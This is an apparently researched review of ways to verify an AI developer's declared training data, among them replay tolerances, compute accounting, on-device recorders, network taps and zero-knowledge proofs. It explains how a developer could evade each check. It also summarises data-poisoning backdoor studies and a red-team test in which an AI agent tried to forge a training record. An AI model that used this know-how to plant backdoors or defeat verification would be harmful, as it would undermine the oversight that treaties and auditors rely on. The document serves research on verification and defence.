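In the tests of simple cheating, the provider left out one of the ten parts of a batch, reused an old gradient, trained at lower precision than declared, or altered the input data. The boundary detected every case with no false rejections. When the auditor checked one step at a time, changing a single token in Qwen3-4B's input made the gradient differences on average about 700 times as large as the boundary allowed.

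### One attack against four kinds of check

A more capable attacker knows the verification rule and stays just within it. To simulate this, the researchers chose 100 test inputs on which the model was correct but its second choice was a close runner-up. The attacker tries to make the model switch to the second choice. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on the declared batch, computes another on a batch containing the wrong answer, and trains on:

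normal gradient + λ × target gradient

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and the attacker uses the largest value that still passes the check. This amounts to training on undeclared data with an adjustable weight. With no check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the Qwen3-4B inputs.

| Check | Attack success on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Memorization test | 86% |
| Comparing the model's behaviour with six honest copies | 64% |
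| Weight-distance replay, every step | 0% |
| Weight-distance replay, 2,000-step intervals | 100% |
| OVIG, every step | 0% |
| OVIG, 2,000-step intervals | 0% |

The memorization test did not limit the attack, because these tests do not detect added data. The attacker trained on all the declared data and only added to it.

With weight-distance replay, the attack's success rate rose with the length of the interval, from 5% at 10 steps to 13% at 100, 31% at 400 and 100% at 2,000. The last figure is higher than the rate with no check, probably because the attacker had more steps to work with. Weight distance did much worse on the image classifier, where the attack succeeded 60% of the time even when the auditor replayed single steps. OVIG's boundary kept the attack's success rate at 0% on all three models tested, at every interval length.

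Over 100 steps, the attack that passed single-step weight-distance checks had a 0% success rate, but it still raised the score of the wrong answer by 0.00013 on average, compared with 0.62 for the unchecked attack. If the effect grew steadily, it would reach 1.3 over a million steps, more than enough to change the answers. Under OVIG's boundary, it would reach about 0.015. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that weight-distance replay could fail in a long run even if the verifier replayed every step.

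Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the attack either. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the model's answer on all ten inputs they targeted, but its overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

These results come from fine-tuning. In most of the Qwen3-4B tests, training changed only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, and in the largest test it changed about 1 billion. It is unclear whether the boundary would work in pretraining, where every weight changes. *OVIG* also used its own simplified versions of the competing checks. Its version of the memorization test, for instance, used segments of 10 steps, while Choi and colleagues used 1,000. *OVIG* describes the experiment as a comparison of methods, not of complete systems, and excludes attacks on the optimizer state.

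The scheme also depends on honest calibration and on a committee with an honest majority, which two rival governments might struggle to assemble. It lets the auditors see the training data. In the example used to estimate overhead, the committee replays 25 of 500 intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computation needed for training. A single false interval would go undetected 95% of the time, so the provider must put down a deposit that it loses if caught. That may deter a company hired to fine-tune a model, but is unlikely to deter a government with a strategic reason to cheat.

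### Can frontier training be repeated exactly?

If a replay gave exactly the same bits as the original run, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Researchers disagree about whether exact replay is practical for the largest models.

*OVIG* argues that exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimized training systems. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* offers one solution, in which the trainer logs rounding decisions so that an auditor can reproduce them. *OVIG* estimates that this would require over 1,100 times as much storage and data transfer as its own method. More broadly, exact replay depends on every part of the system, including the maths libraries, network communication and data loading. A single component that adds numbers in a varying order, or a software update between the run and the replay, is enough to break it.

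The opposing view is that developers are already solving the problem for their own reasons. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic end to end. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) explains that identical results help with debugging and keep later stages of training consistent. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), a paper on exact reinforcement learning, cites an October 2026 post by NVIDIA about deterministic pretraining at scale. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem", although the overheads it reports are for running models, not training them.

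The cost estimates vary enormously:

| Source | What it covers | Cost of exactness |
|---|---|---|
| *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* | Matrix multiplication in a fixed order | About 20% lower throughput |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | Running an 8-billion-weight model | 61.5% lower throughput, later cut to about 34% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining, exact across different makers' chips | 5 to 7 times slower |

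Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two goals. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on any supported machine. Determinism is enough if the verifier can use the same chips and software as the developer. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. But any overhead from determinism applies to the whole run, not just the replayed segments. If it came close to the 20% estimated for matrix multiplication, it would far exceed the 1% that Shavit expected developers to accept readily. The overhead would be less of an obstacle for a developer like DeepSeek that wants determinism anyway.

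Making training reproducible across different types of chip slows it down much more. Donaghy's team at the company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, so that anyone could replay any training step on an ordinary GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple computer. Every chip adds numbers in the same fixed order, and the order of the data does not depend on how many machines take part. To replay a step, a single machine does the work of each GPU in the cluster in turn and combines the gradients in the order the cluster used. Training was 5.2 times slower than with standard software on 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times slower on 8. The team limited the slowdown by using 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic; in the more usual bfloat16 format, training on 8 GPUs was 12.2 times slower.

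If replay were exact, the verifier would only have to compare two hashes, and a single undeclared document in a replayed segment would almost always change the result. This matters for backdoors, which Donaghy and colleagues note may need only a few examples. *Verde* (2025), several of whose authors later worked on OPEN-1B, dismisses memorization tests and replay with a tolerance as perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks. However, with an exact check, one hardware fault during training could make an honestly declared segment fail.

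Exact replay would not make the verifier more likely to pick the right segment. OPEN-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If the developer had used an undeclared document in just one of them, a verifier who replayed 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues hope many volunteers will each replay a few steps until they have covered the whole run. They can ask for this because they have published all the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. If a developer kept these secret, volunteers could not help, and the verifier would have to replay the entire run to be sure of finding the document.

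## Looking for data that was not declared

A verifier can't use a memorization test to find out whether the developer trained on undeclared data, because they have no examples of that data to test. Membership inference helps only when the verifier already suspects a particular text, such as a copyrighted book.

Some rules depend entirely on whether a developer used undeclared data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would scrape the web and license the results to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would have to check that developers who claim to use its data use nothing else. Finding traces of the trust's data in a model would not prove this, because the same traces would appear if the developer had also scraped other sites.

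The verifier can look for side effects instead. Extra data moves the weights, takes up computing time and changes what the model knows.

### Extra data in one segment

Choi and colleagues tested the first of these effects on their GPT-2 run, in which each segment held about 490 million tokens. They enlarged the 1st, 10th or 18th segment, either by 50% with more web text (roughly 246 million tokens) or by 5% with GitHub code (roughly 25 million). They repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

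The memorization test on a 1% sample showed no difference between the honest and altered segments.

The distance between consecutive checkpoints was more revealing and spiked visibly at the altered segments. If the extra text goes into separate batches, 50% more data adds 500 steps to a 1,000-step segment. As a rough guide, the weights would move 22% further if the steps were in unrelated directions and 50% further if they were all in the same direction. For 5% more data, the increase would be only 2.5% to 5%, but code differs from web text and may move the weights in a different direction.

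Choi and colleagues replayed the altered segments on the declared data alone. The results differed from the declared checkpoints by more than repeated honest runs differed from each other, so replay distinguished both kinds of addition from hardware noise.

They repeated the experiment on the 70-million-weight Pythia model, adding 1/32 more data from the same source to the 1st, 72nd or 143rd segment, with five seeds. Replay again detected the addition. They report a suspicious spike in the weight change only for the 72nd segment, in the middle of training. The weights normally move a long way at the start and very little at the end, which may make a small increase harder to notice at those times.

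These are the smallest additions they tried, at about 5% of a GPT-2 segment and 3% of a Pythia segment. The smallest addition that replay could detect at this segment length is unknown.

### How to hide an addition

A developer can suppress the spike by dropping one declared example for every undeclared example they add. Choi and colleagues describe this combination but report no experiment on it.

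If a developer replaces 5% of a segment's news articles with code, the test for data subtraction can probably detect the swap because the developer has dropped declared examples. If the developer replaces only 0.5%, the upper bound λ on the skipped share rises by about a third of the sampling error in a 1% sample. The verifier would miss this smaller swap, even though the developer has trained on 2.5 million undeclared tokens.

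Replaying the segment might still reveal the swap, but without a spike, the verifier has to find that segment by random sampling. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments. If two of Pythia's 143 segments are false and the verifier replays five at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 7%.

### How little data can matter

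Whether these gaps are serious depends on what a developer could achieve with so little data. Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set, help to estimate this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, using three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, data quantity and number of poisoned documents.

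Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Success was judged by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is. A rise above 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

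The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That is far less than any addition Choi and colleagues tested:

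| Undeclared data | Tokens | Multiple of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more web text in one GPT-2 segment | 246 million | 585 |
| One thirty-second more text in one Pythia segment | About 66 million | 156 |
| 5% more data, as code, in one GPT-2 segment | 25 million | 59 |
| 250 poisoned documents | 0.42 million | 1 |

All the poison would fit into one of the GPT-2 run's 18,000 batches, but packing it so tightly might not work. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of each batch. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Even so, the backdoor took hold within a few hundred steps, so a developer could fit the poisoning into one 1,000-step segment.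 Later training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, which gives the developer a reason to choose a late segment.

Spreading out the poisoned documents makes them easier to find if the verifier can replay training exactly. If 250 documents were scattered over 18 segments, each would contain about 14, and an exact replay of almost any segment would fail to match. A verifier that allowed a tolerance would probably accept all 18, since 14 documents are only 0.005% of a segment. Shorter segments would help. When the auditors in *OVIG* compared gradients after every step, they could detect a change to a single token.

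Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, so a verifier worried about backdoors could replay the whole fine-tuning run.

These backdoors only make a model produce gibberish or switch languages after a trigger, which is much easier to learn than writing working exploits. The experiments don't show that 250 documents could teach a model a new skill. A detection limit of millions of tokens may therefore be enough to enforce a rule against training on exploit code, but it is too coarse for a rule against backdoors. An outsider could also plant the same documents on the public web. They would then be part of the declared data, and replay would reveal no discrepancy.

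### Training that happened before the declared run

A developer could train on undeclared data before the declared run instead of during it. Suppose they train a model on exploit code for two months, then use its weights to start a run on news articles. They declare only the second run and falsely state that its starting weights were random. Everything else in the declaration is true, so the model shows the usual memorization of each declared segment, and a verifier who replayed every segment would find that they all match.

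Certified starting weights prevent this version of the lie, because weights that have already been through two months of training will not match the ones derived from the declared data. Renumbering the hidden units to disguise a copied model does not get around this check, because each weight must equal the certified weight in the same position.

The developer can still declare the correct random weights as checkpoint 0 and present a descendant of the secretly trained model as checkpoint 1. This is a joined run with the join in the first segment. Choi and colleagues check that the validation loss changes smoothly, and here it would fall much faster than 1,000 steps of training could explain. But even in an honest run, the loss falls steeply and the weights move a long way at first, so the verifier should replay the first segment in every audit. That would take about 5.6% of the original training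 computation for the 18-segment GPT-2 run and 0.7% for a run with 143 segments.

For a fine-tuned model, the verifier also needs declarations for the model it was fine-tuned from and for any earlier models behind that one. Baker and colleagues suggest a related rule for treaties, an "origin constraint", which would require any model that a developer runs on a large scale to have a declared training history. A state might still train a model in secret, but it could not openly serve that model to millions of users without inventing a history for it.

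A verifier who suspects a particular ancestor can check for it using the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, but needs a record of the order of the ancestor's training data. An outsider would find it difficult to use this test on OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, because the most likely ancestors are OpenAI's own models.

### Accounting for the computing time

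Training on extra data takes chip time. If the verifier knows how much computing a developer did and can match all of it to declared work, no chip time is left for undeclared training. The developer could train on undeclared data only by skipping some of the declared work, which the test for data subtraction may detect.

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe three ways to do it. The simplest counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares the total with the hours the declared work should have taken:

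hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the work achieves. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and about 50% is common in training. If the verifier assumes 50% but the developer has secretly reached 55%, the declared work takes only 91% of the expected hours, and the developer can use the other 9% for undeclared training. If an honest developer reaches only 45%, a tenth of its chip time is unexplained. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, to leave less room for cheating, and suggest that the verifier could help honest developers reach it.

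In the second approach, the verifier estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. That number includes repeated calculations, because training software often recomputes intermediate results to save memory. The verifier therefore has to limit how much repetition the developer can claim. In the third approach, the verifier compares power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Training on exploit code would presumably draw power in much the same way as training on news, so a match would not show which data the developer used.

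None of these methods could detect a small addition. The 25 million tokens of code in Choi and colleagues' experiment amounted to 0.28% of the GPT-2 run, which is less than the 1% to 2% by which throughput varied with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. Compute accounting is better suited to finding a second training run or a long period of undeclared pretraining.

It also depends on the declared work being genuine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of how much hidden computing a power meter can rule out, assumes that the declared computation ran and relies on other methods, such as re-execution, to prove it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate a declaration. A developer could claim to have run the same job more often than they did, or submit code containing calculations that don't affect the result, then skip those calculations. The verifier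 can look for duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations harder to detect.

A developer might also hide training among the chips that serve a model to users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips can detect this, because the chips in a large training run work in step. Its test caught most disguised runs within a day. The most successful disguise escaped detection about one time in seven over the same period, but it required 93% more computation to reach the same loss. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a different check, in which a data centre could prove, without revealing confidential information, that its work has a property that serving a model naturally has but frontier training cannot have.

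All of this covers only the data centres the verifier knows about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines whether a country's electricity consumption could be used to set an upper bound on how much undeclared training takes place in other data centres. It leaves out data centres that generate their own power.

Baker and colleagues say that a verifier measuring power use inside known data centres would need tamper-resistant sensors and enclosures, inspections for hidden cables and generators, and probably a small computing cluster that both sides trust. They say the sensors, the enclosures and the models for predicting power use still need research. The memory fingerprints in Shavit's framework would make some of these measurements unnecessary, since a fingerprint that cannot be traced to any declared transcript is evidence of undeclared work.

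### Reading undeclared data from the weights

A verifier with two checkpoints can also try to work out what the model learned between them. Researchers have developed several methods for this since 2025, most of which compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched a public collection of text for examples that would have moved a model from its starting weights towards its final weights. They computed the update each candidate would cause and compared its direction with the direction from the starting weights to the final ones. They then built up a set of examples whose combined update pointed in that direction.

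The experiment used a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 news items to sort news into four topics. The method chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and a new model trained on them sorted 80% of test items correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. But the chosen passages were only slightly closer to the real data than random ones were, with a distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11. Recovering the real examples would have reduced the distance to about 0.69. The method had found a useful substitute for the training data, from which a verifier could tell that a model had learned to classify news, but not which articles the developer used.

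In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on 5,000 examples drawn from known categories, such as news topics. Their method measures how strongly sample texts from each category would move the model along the path from its original weights to its fine-tuned ones, and a small neural network converts these measurements into percentages. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing that all categories were equally common.

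An error of 10 points is too large for the method to detect a 5% addition. The method also divides the whole dataset among the categories that the verifier supplies, so if none of them covered exploit code, it would assign that code to some other category. A verifier might have access to the real intermediate checkpoints, but using them gave slightly worse estimates than using blends of the first and last weights.

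Other methods don't require the verifier to guess the topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. They averaged the differences over the first few tokens of 10,000 texts. The average difference pointed to words related to the fine-tuning, even though the texts were not. When they amplified this difference in a model fine-tuned on false baking advice, the model brought up recipes in unrelated conversations.

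They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many messages.

The clues became much weaker when the fine-tuning data was more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's guesses were on average no better than naming the broad subject. Choi and colleagues' experiment used 20 tokens of declared web text for every token of added code, ten times the highest dilution that Minder and colleagues tried. Broad training to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

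Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail without looking inside the model. They generated text from nearly empty prompts, such as "The", and scored each possible next token by:

score = (1 + β) × log(probability after fine-tuning) − β × log(probability before)

With β = 1, the score favours tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. Suppose the probability of one token rises from 0.001 to 0.03, while another stays at 0.2. Before rescaling, the first gets a weight of 0.03²/0.001 = 0.9 and the second gets 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2, so the generator usually outputs the first. A separate rule excludes tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns a very low probability.

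In tests on five sets of invented facts, each taught to four models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered at least two specific details, such as names or numbers, in 16 of the 20 cases. The AI model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly made up an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, and her name appeared in the output for all five sets, though nobody had meant to teach it. A verifier could use such patterns to detect undeclared text written by another AI model. The method also correctly identified all four datasets in a model fine-tuned on a mixture of reasoning problems, so the training data doesn't always need to cover a single topic.

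*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) adds a small trained component to a fine-tuned model so that the model can describe in words how its behaviour has changed. *WaXup* (2026) aims to make such descriptions more reliable and describes itself as a first step towards realistic models.

General-purpose AI models can read some things directly from another network's weights, but they don't reliably identify its training data. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Claude correctly described part of how the networks copied text in all 15 attempts, but it answered "English" all 15 times. In the study Kundu was repeating, GPT-6 Astra had named the right language in all six attempts, on different networks. A verifier who tested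 Claude only on English models would have thought its answers were always right, so such tests need models trained on unexpected data.

None of these experiments checked a developer's declaration or involved a developer who was trying to hide data. A verifier could apply the methods to the checkpoints at the start and end of a training segment. If the developer had declared news but the results pointed to exploits, the verifier could replay the segment. Finding nothing unusual would not rule out undeclared data, especially a small amount mixed into varied text. Liu and Sharma avoid this search by recording fingerprints of the batches during training.

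## Recording the data while training runs

A verifier can require the developer to run a recorder during training, instead of searching the finished weights for undeclared data. For every update, the recorder logs fingerprints of the weights before the update, the batch, and the weights after it. It also recomputes a random sample of updates straight away. If one of these updates used any data besides the logged batch, the recomputed weights will not match the logged fingerprint.

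Liu and Sharma released Witnesses, a system of this kind, in September 2026. They designed it so that researchers could publish certified training runs on a public leaderboard without anyone having to repeat them.

### What the recorder does at each update

At the start of a run, the recorder logs the starting weights, the settings and a hash of the compiled program that performs each update. It also measures the program's size, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside the code. For each update, the recorder then:

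1. logs a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch,
2. waits for the developer's chips to perform the update, and logs fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state,
3. hashes these entries together with the previous record and a secret key, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1,
4. checks the update if the number is 0.01 or less, by restoring the old weights and optimizer state, running the registered program on the logged batch and comparing the results,
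5. signs the record and replaces the signing key with a new one.

Each record contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain.

The verifier needs only an ordinary processor. They check the signatures and the results of the recomputed updates, and confirm that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. They also compute the released model's fingerprint and look for it in the chain, so the developer can't present the record of a different run.

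The developer learns whether the recorder will check an update only after both sets of weights are in the log. Without the secret key, the developer can't predict which updates will be checked, and so can't keep reordering the batch until a false update would go unchecked.

A developer could also restart the whole run after an unlucky draw. To prevent this, the protocol allows one attempt per registered run and rejects any run that stops early. Large training runs often crash for innocent reasons, so a version for general use would need a safe way to resume them.

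The recomputation uses the same chips and program as the original update, so the recorder can require an exact match, which leaves no margin of error for a developer to exploit.

### How the weight fingerprint works

At each update, the recorder multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed random vectors and hashes the results, because copying every weight out of the chips for hashing would be slow.

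Suppose a row has two weights, a and b, and the recorder computes the fingerprint 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing either weight alone changes the fingerprint. But raising a by 4 and lowering b by 3 leaves it the same, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. In general, with l random directions, any change that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. The recorder therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight when it checks an update, since that weight may be one of those altered.

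This leaves a gap in the formal guarantee. A developer could compute the correct update from the declared data, then add a small change, learned from undeclared data, that leaves the fingerprint the same. The optimizer state would still be correct, so only the check that compares a single weight could expose the change. If a row has 2,000 weights and the fingerprint uses 20 directions, the smallest hidden change alters 21 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, each check would have about a 1 in 95 million chance of finding it. A change that taught the model something useful would probably alter many more weights, which would raise the chance of detection in proportion.

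Liu and Sharma tested this kind of attack on a model with 100 million weights. They optimized the weights to change the model's output on chosen 64-token sequences while trying to keep its fingerprint and its output on training text the same. In one version, they restricted the weight changes to directions that the fingerprint should miss. The fingerprint still differed measurably for every altered model they reported. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one small model.

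### Asking whether a text was used

The recorder hashes each batch in two ways. An ordinary cryptographic hash fixes the batch as a whole, and a rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens, which lets a verifier search for a particular passage. For tokens t₁ to t_L, a base a and a large prime p, the rolling hash is:

hash = (t₁ × a^(L−1) + t₂ × a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod p

The rolling hash is fast to compute because each window reuses the previous window's result. If we ignore the prime and use three-token windows and base 10, the tokens 4, 7, 2 and 9 give 472 for the first window. To get the second, the recorder subtracts 400, multiplies by 10 and adds 9, which gives 729.

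To check whether the developer used a certain article, a verifier computes the hashes of its windows and looks them up in the record. With windows of 32 tokens, as in Liu and Sharma's sample code, a 1,000-token article has 969 windows. Changing one token changes the hashes of at most 32 windows, so at least 937 still match, whereas a single hash of the whole article would not. The check would still miss a paraphrase or a translation.

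Both answers depend on the sampled checks. If the article appears in the record, the checks make it unlikely that the developer logged it without training on it. If it doesn't appear, the developer could have used it only in an update whose logged batch was false. The verifier therefore gets statistical evidence that the article was not used, which none of the memorization tests can provide.

The searchable record is large because it contains nearly one hash per training token. At 8 bytes each, the hashes for the 8.8 billion tokens of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take up about 70 gigabytes. Anyone who has both the record and a particular text can also test whether the developer used that text, which may reveal more about the data than the developer would like.

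### The odds of missing a false update

If the recorder checks each update with probability 0.01, and a check always exposes a false update, the chance that k false updates all go undetected is 0.99^k, or 99% for a single update. The second assumption is fair for ordinary training on undeclared data with AdamW, because the extra gradients also change the optimizer state, which the recorder compares in full.

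| False updates | All escape, 1% checked | All escape, 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.00002% |
| 460 | 1% | less than one in a billion |

The chance of catching a developer depends on how many updates they have to falsify, not on the length of the run. Souly and colleagues' backdoor that switched a model from English to German took hold within a few hundred steps, so a developer who planted it would probably be caught. But a developer who could achieve their aim in 20 updates would escape four times out of five.

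Liu and Sharma report that checking 1% of updates detects added, dropped and substituted data with near certainty at the quantities known to poison a model. Their detection rates closely matched the theory. However, they spread the false data evenly over the run, which makes it easiest to detect because it maximizes the number of false updates.

They also compared the system with Choi and colleagues' memorization test, which, as expected, was much worse at detecting added data. They left out the other half of Choi and colleagues' method, segment replay, which did detect additions.

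The system ran on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. That slowdown is close to the 20% that Shavit expected developers to resist. All the tests used one or two GPUs, so it is unclear how the slowdown and memory use would change on a cluster of thousands.

### The recorder runs on the developer's machine

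Everything so far assumes that the recorder logs the data accurately, but it is a program on a computer that the developer controls. A developer who extracted the recorder's secret keys could sign a false record that passed every test.

Liu and Sharma protect the keys with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that even someone who can read all its code can't easily find the keys inside. They assume the developer can't copy, modify or imitate this part of the recorder. The recorder shares a Python interpreter with the developer's code. To guard against tampering, it repeatedly hashes its functions and rejects risky commands, a defence they call "best-effort".

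They gave the software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The test is weak evidence that the software would withstand an attack by a government, which could assign a team of specialists for months and has physical control of the machines.

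The design also allows the recorder to run inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which would prove, without relying on hidden keys, that the recorder had followed its program. Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation because it is faster, which may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, where a forger could gain only a better ranking. But two rival governments would want at least some of the evidence to come from a device the developer does not control.

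### Network taps as outside witnesses

A large model doesn't fit on one server, so the servers in a training cluster exchange intermediate results and gradients at every step. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. If the verifier installs taps between the servers and each tap hashes the data it copies, the developer can't later claim to have done a training run whose messages don't match those hashes.

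According to Baker and colleagues, it would be very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, which carry terabytes per second. The links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but their traffic reveals less about the computation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine taps with zero-knowledge proofs. Their first proof, described earlier, shows that one training step from the committed starting weights used records the auditor picked at random from the committed dataset. The resulting weights become the first link in a public hash chain. The developer could still switch to other data after that step.

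Further proofs cover the rest of the run. At every step, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values for each layer of the model and add the hashes to the chain, while the taps hash the traffic between servers. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link and reveals a secret random seed that it had committed to earlier. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The developer repeats those calculations and proves that they agree with the committed data, the hash chain and the taps' hashes.

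The auditor checks only a sample of the numbers in each calculation. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all the errors with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The weak point is that the auditor also checks only a sample of the training steps. An auditor who samples 1,000 steps would almost certainly catch a developer who falsified 1% of the run, but would have only a 1% chance of finding a single false step among 100,000.

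Suppose a developer trains on α times as much data as declared and passes it off as the declared data. Only 1/α of the steps then use committed records, so Q random checks of the training inputs all miss the false ones with probability:

Pr( all Q checks miss ) = (1/α)^Q = α^(−Q)

To have a 99% chance of detecting added data, the auditor needs 7 checks if the developer doubled the data and 49 if they increased it by a tenth. To catch an addition as small as the GitHub code in Choi and colleagues' experiment, about 0.28% of the run, the auditor would need more than 1,600 checks. If the developer instead trains for extra steps, the auditor can compare the number of exchanges the taps recorded with the number of steps declared.

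### An estimate of the cost

No one has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs for a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of the added cost would come from making training deterministic. They measured the overhead of determinism on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, where it rose from 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with 8,192. The figures for hashing and proving on a frontier-scale run are estimates.

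They expect a full proof of one step of the 405-billion-weight model to take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost roughly $14,000. An auditor would therefore ask mostly for proofs of small parts of a step. In their example, about 10,600 partial proofs and ten full ones cost $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Earlier estimates had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. This method is cheaper because ordinary GPUs do the computation and the proofs only have to show that sampled results are correct.

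The estimates apply to dense pretraining, in which every weight is used for every token. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or training spread over several data centres. The taps also can't record traffic between chips inside a server. If those chips share the work of a single layer, making their communication deterministic with existing software cuts its speed by 64% to 89%. The 2% to 10% estimate doesn't include this slowdown, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid with custom software.

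They identify the proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients, as the greatest technical risk. As of June 2026, no one had produced such a proof for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is a model with only a million weights. The auditor also needs a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the model, and current communication software provides no stable format for this.

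### Taps around a whole cluster

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that doesn't depend on new kinds of proof. Taps send the verifier only hashes, and the developer keeps the underlying data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must load the matching data into an isolated computing facility inside the data centre. There, at least three sets of computers repeat the declared work, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The facility releases a result only if their outputs agree.

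The system is better suited to models in use than to training. Users' requests and the model's replies are small, so a tap can record them where they enter and leave a group of a few hundred chips. Cankaya notes that, for training, the verifier must either place taps around a much larger group, perhaps the whole cluster, or tap the very fast links over which the chips exchange gradients. The second option would probably require taps that record random samples of the traffic.

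Taps around the whole cluster would record the training data on its way in. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose using such taps to hash everything that crosses a data centre's boundary. A developer could get around the taps by storing undeclared data inside before the verifier installed them. To rule this out, the verifier could use a memory wipe, which Cankaya's overview also describes. The verifier would fill all the memory and storage with random data, then ask for randomly chosen parts of it back. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives.

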